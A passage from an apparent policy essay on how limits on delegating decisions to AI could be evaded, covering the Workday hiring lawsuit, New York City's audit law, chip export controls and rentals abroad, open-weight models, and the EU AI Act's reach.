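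Even so, a gap can remain if a vendor secretly designs its software to reject older people. The employers who used it would not have intended to discriminate, and the vendor would say it had rejected nobody. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's agency theory go ahead, partly to avoid such loopholes, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, had supported Mobley on this point.

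The ruling resembles joint liability in reverse. California's clothing law lets workers claim from the company that ordered the work, while Mobley wants to claim from the software vendor that did the work. Suing the vendor is more practical, because an applicant who sued employers one at a time would have to find out which ones had used the software and file more than 100 lawsuits.

AI rules should be easier to enforce than homework rules because there are few vendors. More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software, so a judgment against Workday could affect hiring at thousands of them. But an employer can build its own screening tool on a general-purpose AI model, and a rule aimed at large vendors might encourage that.

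In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law protects employees, but not applicants, from practices that unintentionally disadvantage older people. HR Dive reported that two federal appeals courts had read the law that way. Under that reading, this part of the law would not cover any automated rejection of a job applicant. Judge Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the point before the case ended, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

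More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and reject wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). SCHUFA had similarly told OQ that it did not make the decisions itself.

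Workday also argued that there was no evidence its AI had scored most of the people in the group. Each employer decides whether to switch on the disputed features. Of the employers the applicants described, 112 had switched them on and nearly 500 had not. Workday said that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from both kinds of employer.

That comparison proves little, since most job applications fail with or without AI. The claim depends on whether older applicants failed more often where the features were on. The applicants' expert did not analyze age, because the data that Workday and others had produced contained no ages. Even complete vendor logs may therefore be insufficient to test a claim if they omit facts such as applicants' ages.

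The judge will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated or that Workday is liable. So far, the case shows only that a vendor cannot end such a lawsuit at the outset by saying that its customers made the decisions.

### New York City's definition

New York City requires employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor test it each year for race and sex bias. They must also publish the results and notify applicants. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the law covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. City officials then defined that phrase narrowly, so the law applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

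Suppose an employer ranks its applicants by a software score, an interview and a work sample. The law applies if the score counts for 40 percent and the others for 30 percent each, but not if the interview counts for 40 percent and the score for 30, even though the same software scores the same people. The employer itself judges how much weight the score has.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, or about 5 percent, and notices to applicants from 13. An outsider cannot tell whether each of the other employers did not use such software, decided that its software fell outside the definition, or ignored the law.

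The published audits may also overrepresent employers with good results. An audit divides each group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. If an employer advances 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75, below the 0.8 that American officials often treat as a warning sign. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. Such ratios may be typical of the software employers use, or employers with worse results may have concluded that the law did not apply to them.

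The city did little to find out. In December 2025 state auditors called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The auditors found 17 possible breaches at the same companies, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The city has since promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

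The fines are large enough, at up to $1,500 per violation per day, that an employer that used unaudited software on 250 days could owe about $375,000. But an employer that expects nobody to check can ignore the law openly, as Kanchipuram's loom owners did, without needing to redesign its hiring to escape the definition. New York is therefore a good example of a boundary that would be easy to cross, but there is much less evidence that employers crossed it because of the law.

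### Employees who use AI without permission

Some employers forbid AI tools, usually to protect confidential information. Samsung banned chatbots such as ChatGPT from company devices and networks in 2023 after employees pasted in sensitive code. Such a ban does not cover employees' own phones.

A 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees surveyed said they had used AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 57 percent said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its output as their own.

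These figures do not measure leakage from bans. An employee can break a policy by entering customer data into a tool that the employer otherwise allows, and can hide AI use where no rule forbids it. Some people who break rules also probably don't admit it in surveys.

The comparison with homework is still useful because in both cases the employer or inspector cannot watch the work and sees only the finished product. American homeworkers understated their hours, whereas an employee with a chatbot has a reason to overstate them, because admitting that a report took twenty minutes may bring more work or raise doubts about whether the job is needed.

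But the firm that gave out work to be done at home wanted it done and profited from the low pay, whereas an employer that bans AI may gain nothing when someone breaks the ban and may lose its secrets. The employer also has more power over the rule-breaker than an inspector had over a family in a tenement. If the employer sets workloads that people can meet only with AI, however, its ban is no more serious than a factory's promise not to subcontract an order it lacks the capacity to fill.

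The fourth premise mostly fails here too. A company is generally responsible for what its employees do in the course of their jobs, so the law still applies to a bank whose loan officer secretly asks a chatbot which applicants to refuse, although the bank is harder to catch.

### Companies run by software

A shell company raises a different problem, because the law may attribute a decision to a company that has no money and nobody behind it. Shipowners already put each vessel in a separate company. In 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that a company might not even need an owner. He claimed that some American statutes would let founders bind a limited liability company to follow a program's decisions and then withdraw, leaving it without members. The software would then control a legal person that could own property and sign contracts, without becoming a legal person itself.

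Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, took the argument further in "Algorithmic Entities" (2018). LoPucki expected companies run by programs to have an advantage in crime, because the threat of prison does not deter a program. LoPucki also doubted that governments would stop these companies, because states and countries compete for the fees that companies pay to register.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written on AI regulation, replied that Bayern had misread the statutes. Legislatures wrote them for companies with members, and a company that loses its last member normally has to find another or dissolve. Courts seem more likely to adopt Scherer's reading, since judges rarely interpret a business statute to allow a result no legislator intended. But Bayern and LoPucki were describing what the law might permit, neither pointed to an actual company, and no ruling has settled the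 matter.

The founders of the American company bZeroX tried to escape regulation by a similar route, though with ordinary trading software rather than AI. Their software let people place leveraged bets on digital currencies. In 2021 they transferred control of it to an online organization, later called Ooki DAO, whose members voted on changes to the code. The founders told members that this would put the business beyond the reach of regulators.

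The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates such trading, still fined the company and its founders $250,000. In 2023 a federal court held that the organization was a "person" under the law and ordered it to pay a further $643,542. Nobody appeared in court to defend it, so the judgment is a weak precedent. Regulators could also find the founders easily, but they might struggle to find people who had planned to stay hidden.

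An ordinary shell company with human owners is the more realistic concern. A lender could place its scoring software in a subsidiary with few assets. The subsidiary would still have to obey Article 22, which has no exemption for small firms, so the shell would help only by limiting what a regulator or claimant could collect. EU law partly addresses this by setting the maximum fine at €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The CJEU held in 2023 that the turnover of the whole corporate group counts, so the maximum for a subsidiary of a group with €5 billion in turnover is €200 million. That fine would be hard to collect from a subsidiary with few assets unless the regulator could also hold the parent responsible.

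American legislators have mostly focused on legal personhood. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny it to AI. Those laws may not stop the arrangement Bayern described, in which the company is the legal person and the software directs it. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, comes closer to stopping it because it would also bar AI systems from serving as company directors, officers or managers. But a company could comply by appointing a human manager who approves whatever the software proposes. A court would then have to decide, as with SCHUFA's score, who had really made the decision.

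## Limits on AI across borders: foreign subsidiaries, rented computing and lax jurisdictions

A Paris bank forbidden to let software refuse loans could send each application to a subsidiary abroad, where software would return a decision within a second. The borrower, the branch and the money would all stay in Paris. A shipowner who uses a flag of convenience also changes which country's law applies without changing the business, but has to file papers for each ship.

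### What would have to move

How people could evade a limit on AI by going abroad depends on what the limit covers. A developer would have to move itself or its computers abroad to escape a ban on developing some kind of AI. A rule about what AI providers may offer could fail if customers downloaded a model from another country or sent their requests to a provider there.

| What moves | What the move takes | Who could notice | Nearest labor case |
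|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Relocating staff or hiring new ones | Almost anyone | Moving a garment factory |
| The computers | Years and large sums to build, or a contract to rent | Chip sellers, power companies, neighbors | Using another factory's spare capacity |
| The model | Copying a file | Perhaps nobody | None |
| The customer's request | An internet connection | The foreign provider | Changing a ship's flag |

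A clothing firm that moves a sewing line abroad has to train new workers and pay freight on every shirt. An AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. An ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy it to another country in a little over two hours, leaving the original in place.

Data centers are much harder to hide. In *How Jensen Huang Built the Backdoor Route*, Emont, Woo and colleagues (2026) describe a Malaysian construction site the size of 117 football fields, where a Chinese company plans to use American chips. But a customer can rent computing in such a place without building anything or ever visiting.

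No country has a general limit on delegation to AI, so no one can measure leakage from one. The closest evidence comes from restrictions on who may obtain AI chips and models.

### Chips outside China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the H200 was the best chip that Chinese customers could buy under license in November 2026 from Nvidia, the leading American chip designer. But for years a Chinese company could rent better chips in Malaysia. Grunewald (2026) explains in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that such rentals were generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

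Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. It installed servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. American officials suspect that some of the chips went to China itself, which would have been illegal. In an audit, Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of the chips, but it later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

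Nearly 400 servers with restricted chips reached China through three companies linked to a Megaspeed executive, according to The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). Nvidia said it had followed the rules and would track its chips more closely.

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of the computing power available to Chinese AI companies. This share differs from the leakage rate, which is the amount of smuggled and rented computing divided by the reduction in legal purchases that the controls caused. Suppose the companies have 100 units of computing, 48 of them smuggled or rented abroad. If the controls reduced legal purchases by 60 units, the leakage rate is 48 ÷ 60, or 0.8. If they reduced legal purchases by 160 units, it is 0.3.

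Some of the renting would also have happened without the controls. Malaysia has spare land and power, and neighboring Singapore stopped approving new data centers from 2019 to 2022. If Chinese companies would have rented 20 of the 48 units anyway, the first rate falls from 0.8 to about 0.5.

Chips made in China complicate the calculation. U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips. If the controls are meant to limit China's computing power, the numerator should also include any extra Chinese chips produced because of the controls.

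On November 19, 2026, a new American rule closed much of the gap for rented computing. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), said it wanted to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions through data centers in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a license for advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

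"Significant" means more than 12 million units on the department's scale of processing performance. An Nvidia H100 is rated at about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 of those chips. Thresholds give firms a reason to stay just below them, as Indian factories did when the threshold was ten workers, but this one applies to the combined total of linked data centers.

Sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a license as well, with an exception for many American companies. The day after the rule took effect, Bessent said that remote access "has been curtailed". That claim was premature, because data centers already serving Chinese companies had 90 days to get a license.

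### Who owns the customer

A rule based on where a customer has its headquarters is harder to avoid than one based on where a chip is, but companies can still buy through subsidiaries. The Commerce Department keeps lists of foreign companies that need a license for American goods. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. The rule adds their stakes together, so it would cover a business owned 30 percent by one listed firm and 20 percent by another.

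The department suspended this rule after about six weeks. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through January 10, 2027, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the trade truce between the United States and China. At the same time, China suspended its own export controls on 16 American entities for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The two governments held back these restrictions as part of a bargain, whereas labor inspectors usually failed to enforce a law because they lacked staff or took bribes.

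Ownership can also be a poor guide to control. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, which could give a lender considerable influence without owning shares. Export rules generally do not apply to sales inside the United States. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reports that both buyers have Chinese owners.

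In September 2025, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, barred companies from using its services if they are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in places where it does not offer those services, such as China. The bar applies wherever the customer operates. Anthropic said that some companies had been getting access through subsidiaries in other countries.

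A year later, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. According to their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies had been taking answers from Claude and other American models since at least late 2024, partly through intermediaries that concealed who was asking. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique but object to its scale here and to the breach of the American companies' terms of use.

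China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). A spokeswoman attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation (*China slams US allegations on AI distillation*, China Daily, 2026).

If the agencies are right, an ownership test does little to stop customers who hide their identity. But the advisory cannot show that Anthropic's ownership rule caused anyone to use intermediaries, because the alleged activity began before the rule. Anthropic's older policy of not offering Claude in China is a more likely cause.

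### From access to delegation

All these measures restrict who can get AI technology but don't limit which decisions a company may hand over to it. Companies have different reasons to try to avoid each kind of rule.

A Chinese AI developer cannot train a large model without chips, and American regulators have little power over it. The Paris bank, by contrast, could go back to using loan officers, and breaking French law would put its banking license, branches and borrowers in France at risk. Leakage should therefore be lower for a limit on loan decisions than for chip controls, provided the law holds the bank responsible for what its foreign subsidiary does.

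However, a loan application sent abroad is harder to detect than a server. Nvidia could send people to count servers in a warehouse, though even then it had trouble finding them all. The application leaves only computer records, which the bank and its subsidiary keep.

One lesson from chips that does carry over is that a limit based on a computer's location is weak if companies can rent a computer elsewhere. The United States learned this with considerable difficulty. A country that banned automated loan decisions only on servers within its borders would probably run into the same problem sooner.

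### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numerical values learned in training, so that anyone can run a copy. Suppose a law required AI providers to refuse requests to decide loan applications. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can see these requests and refuse them. But if a bank downloads the weights and runs the model itself, no provider sees the requests, and the developer cannot take the model back.

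The small number of AI vendors should make AI rules easier to enforce than homework rules, but only while customers need those vendors.

Downloaded models are hard to trace, according to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee. A company can adapt one, rename it and build it into another product. The American company Anysphere built its coding model Composer 2 on a model from China's Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

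Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, so sales figures would not show that they used the models.

No law stopped these companies from using American models, so this is not leakage. They chose Chinese models because those were cheap, worked well and were easy to adapt. But their experience shows that a foreign model can do a lot of everyday work for an American business without a foreign company helping to run it.

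There are good reasons to allow such models. A business that runs one on its own servers does not have to send customers' data to the developer, and can keep using the model if the developer raises its prices or changes its terms. Researchers can study the weights directly. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who warn that restricting Chinese models would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper has an interest in publishing that warning, but the companies' own choices support the point about cost.

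However, the House report says that someone with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing can remove the safeguards from a powerful Chinese model. Developers cannot undo this afterward.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committee chairmen recommended keeping Chinese downloadable models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, listing the models inside each product, and developing American alternatives. They did not propose getting rid of downloadable models altogether. American alternatives would address the chairmen's worry about dependence on China, but they would not help enforce a limit on delegation, because a bank could download an American model just as easily.

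The remaining option is to regulate the user. DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded model could take six months, while it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. If particular models were banned, many users could therefore easily switch to another and keep automating the same decisions. A limit on automating those decisions would apply whichever model they chose.

### The AI Act and results used in Europe

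The EU AI Act is closer to a rule of that kind. It covers companies outside the EU that provide or use an AI system if the system's output "is used in the Union". Its preamble describes an arrangement much like the Paris bank's, in which a European company hires a foreign one to do a job with a high-risk AI system, sends it the data and receives the result. According to the preamble, the act should cover this arrangement so that companies can't use it to avoid the rules.

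The American hot goods rule and the ban on goods from Xinjiang apply to the product, whoever makes it. The AI Act similarly applies to the result. Once its safeguards for credit decisions take effect in December 2027, they will cover a score calculated in Singapore for a loan in France.

Customs officers can hold a shirt at the border and send it to a laboratory, but they have no such chance to inspect a credit score. A refusal written by software can also look exactly like one written by a person. The regulator therefore has to start with the European company that used the result, ask where it came from and demand the records. That should work reasonably well for a French bank, which has a strong incentive to keep its license.

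EU rules are hard to enforce against a company that has no presence in Europe. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet. The Dutch privacy regulator fined it €30.5 million under the GDPR in 2024, after fines from regulators in France, Italy and Greece. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the EU and that the Dutch fine was unenforceable. The regulator said it would look into holding the company's directors personally liable. The AI Act could run into the same problem with a foreign provider that sells directly to individuals online.

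The meaning of "used" may also cause disputes. If a manager in Milan reads a market forecast generated by software in Dubai, the output is plainly used in the Union. The answer is less clear if managers in Dubai use the forecast to decide to close a factory in Milan. The decision would affect workers in Italy, but the company could argue that it used the output abroad.

A British copyright case shows what can happen without a rule of this kind. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI for training an image model on its photographs. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that the finished model was not an infringing copy, so bringing it into the country did not break the law against importing such copies. Nothing suggests that Stability trained the model abroad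 to avoid British law, so this was not leakage, but another company could train abroad for that reason.

### Do AI companies leave?

Companies often warn that regulation will drive them away. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave, and it later opened offices in several European cities.

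Critics of SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill in California, similarly warned that it would drive developers out of the state. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, answered that it would apply to any developer doing business in California, so moving headquarters would not avoid it. The governor vetoed the bill. A milder law took effect in January 2026 and did not cause the leading developers to leave en masse. This is weak evidence that they would stay under stricter rules, because the law mostly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, which costs them little compared with leaving.

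There is better evidence that companies withhold products. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models for text and images in the EU because the rules were too unpredictable. Meta gave up some European users but did not have to relocate. Withholding a product also differs from leakage, unless Europeans got the same service in some other way.

Some AI companies have moved for legal reasons. Manus, an AI agent company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. It had an American investor and relied on American models, so American restrictions on Chinese companies gave it a strong reason to leave. It moved to get access to money and technology rather than to escape a limit on what its software could do.

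Counting the companies that leave a country can miss those that never opened there. A founder who expects strict rules in Paris may start in San Francisco instead, and nobody will record that as a relocation. Economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that venture investment in EU technology companies fell relative to investment in American ones after the GDPR took effect in 2018. Because they studied privacy law and investment, their findings can only suggest how AI rules might affect where new companies start.

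There is little direct evidence so far that AI developers move to escape regulation. Computers have moved more readily than developers, as the Malaysian data centers show. Developers also gain little from moving when a law applies to everyone who serves the market. They would gain more if one country restricted AI development itself and others did not.

### Countries outside an agreement

An international agreement could deal with that problem, but some countries might refuse to join. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a way to put pressure on them. A new organization would certify countries whose AI rules met a common standard. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified countries or to import goods made with AI from them.

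The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, similarly restricted members' trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and eventually every country joined. Port inspections under the Maritime Labour Convention also reduce the advantage of staying out of that convention. But while a laboratory can identify a chemical and inspectors can visit a ship, nobody can reliably tell from a finished product, such as a chair, whether AI managed the factory that made it.

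The chip restriction is more practical because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. A 2025 proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that opposes building superintelligent AI, relies on this concentration. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and track chips to check compliance. Its proponents acknowledge that better training methods could make the limits less effective. Such an agreement would restrict building new models, but companies could keep handing decisions to existing ones.

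The American and Chinese governments discussed human control of AI when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent risks from AI and ensure it always stays under human control, Xinhua reported. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

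Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

The understanding does not cover banks, employers or other civilian users, or bind any third country. Even for the two armies, much depends on what counts as taking part. An officer who approves each target in a few seconds could satisfy Bessent's description, just as a loan officer who spends 30 seconds confirming the software's answer could satisfy a carelessly written rule about credit.
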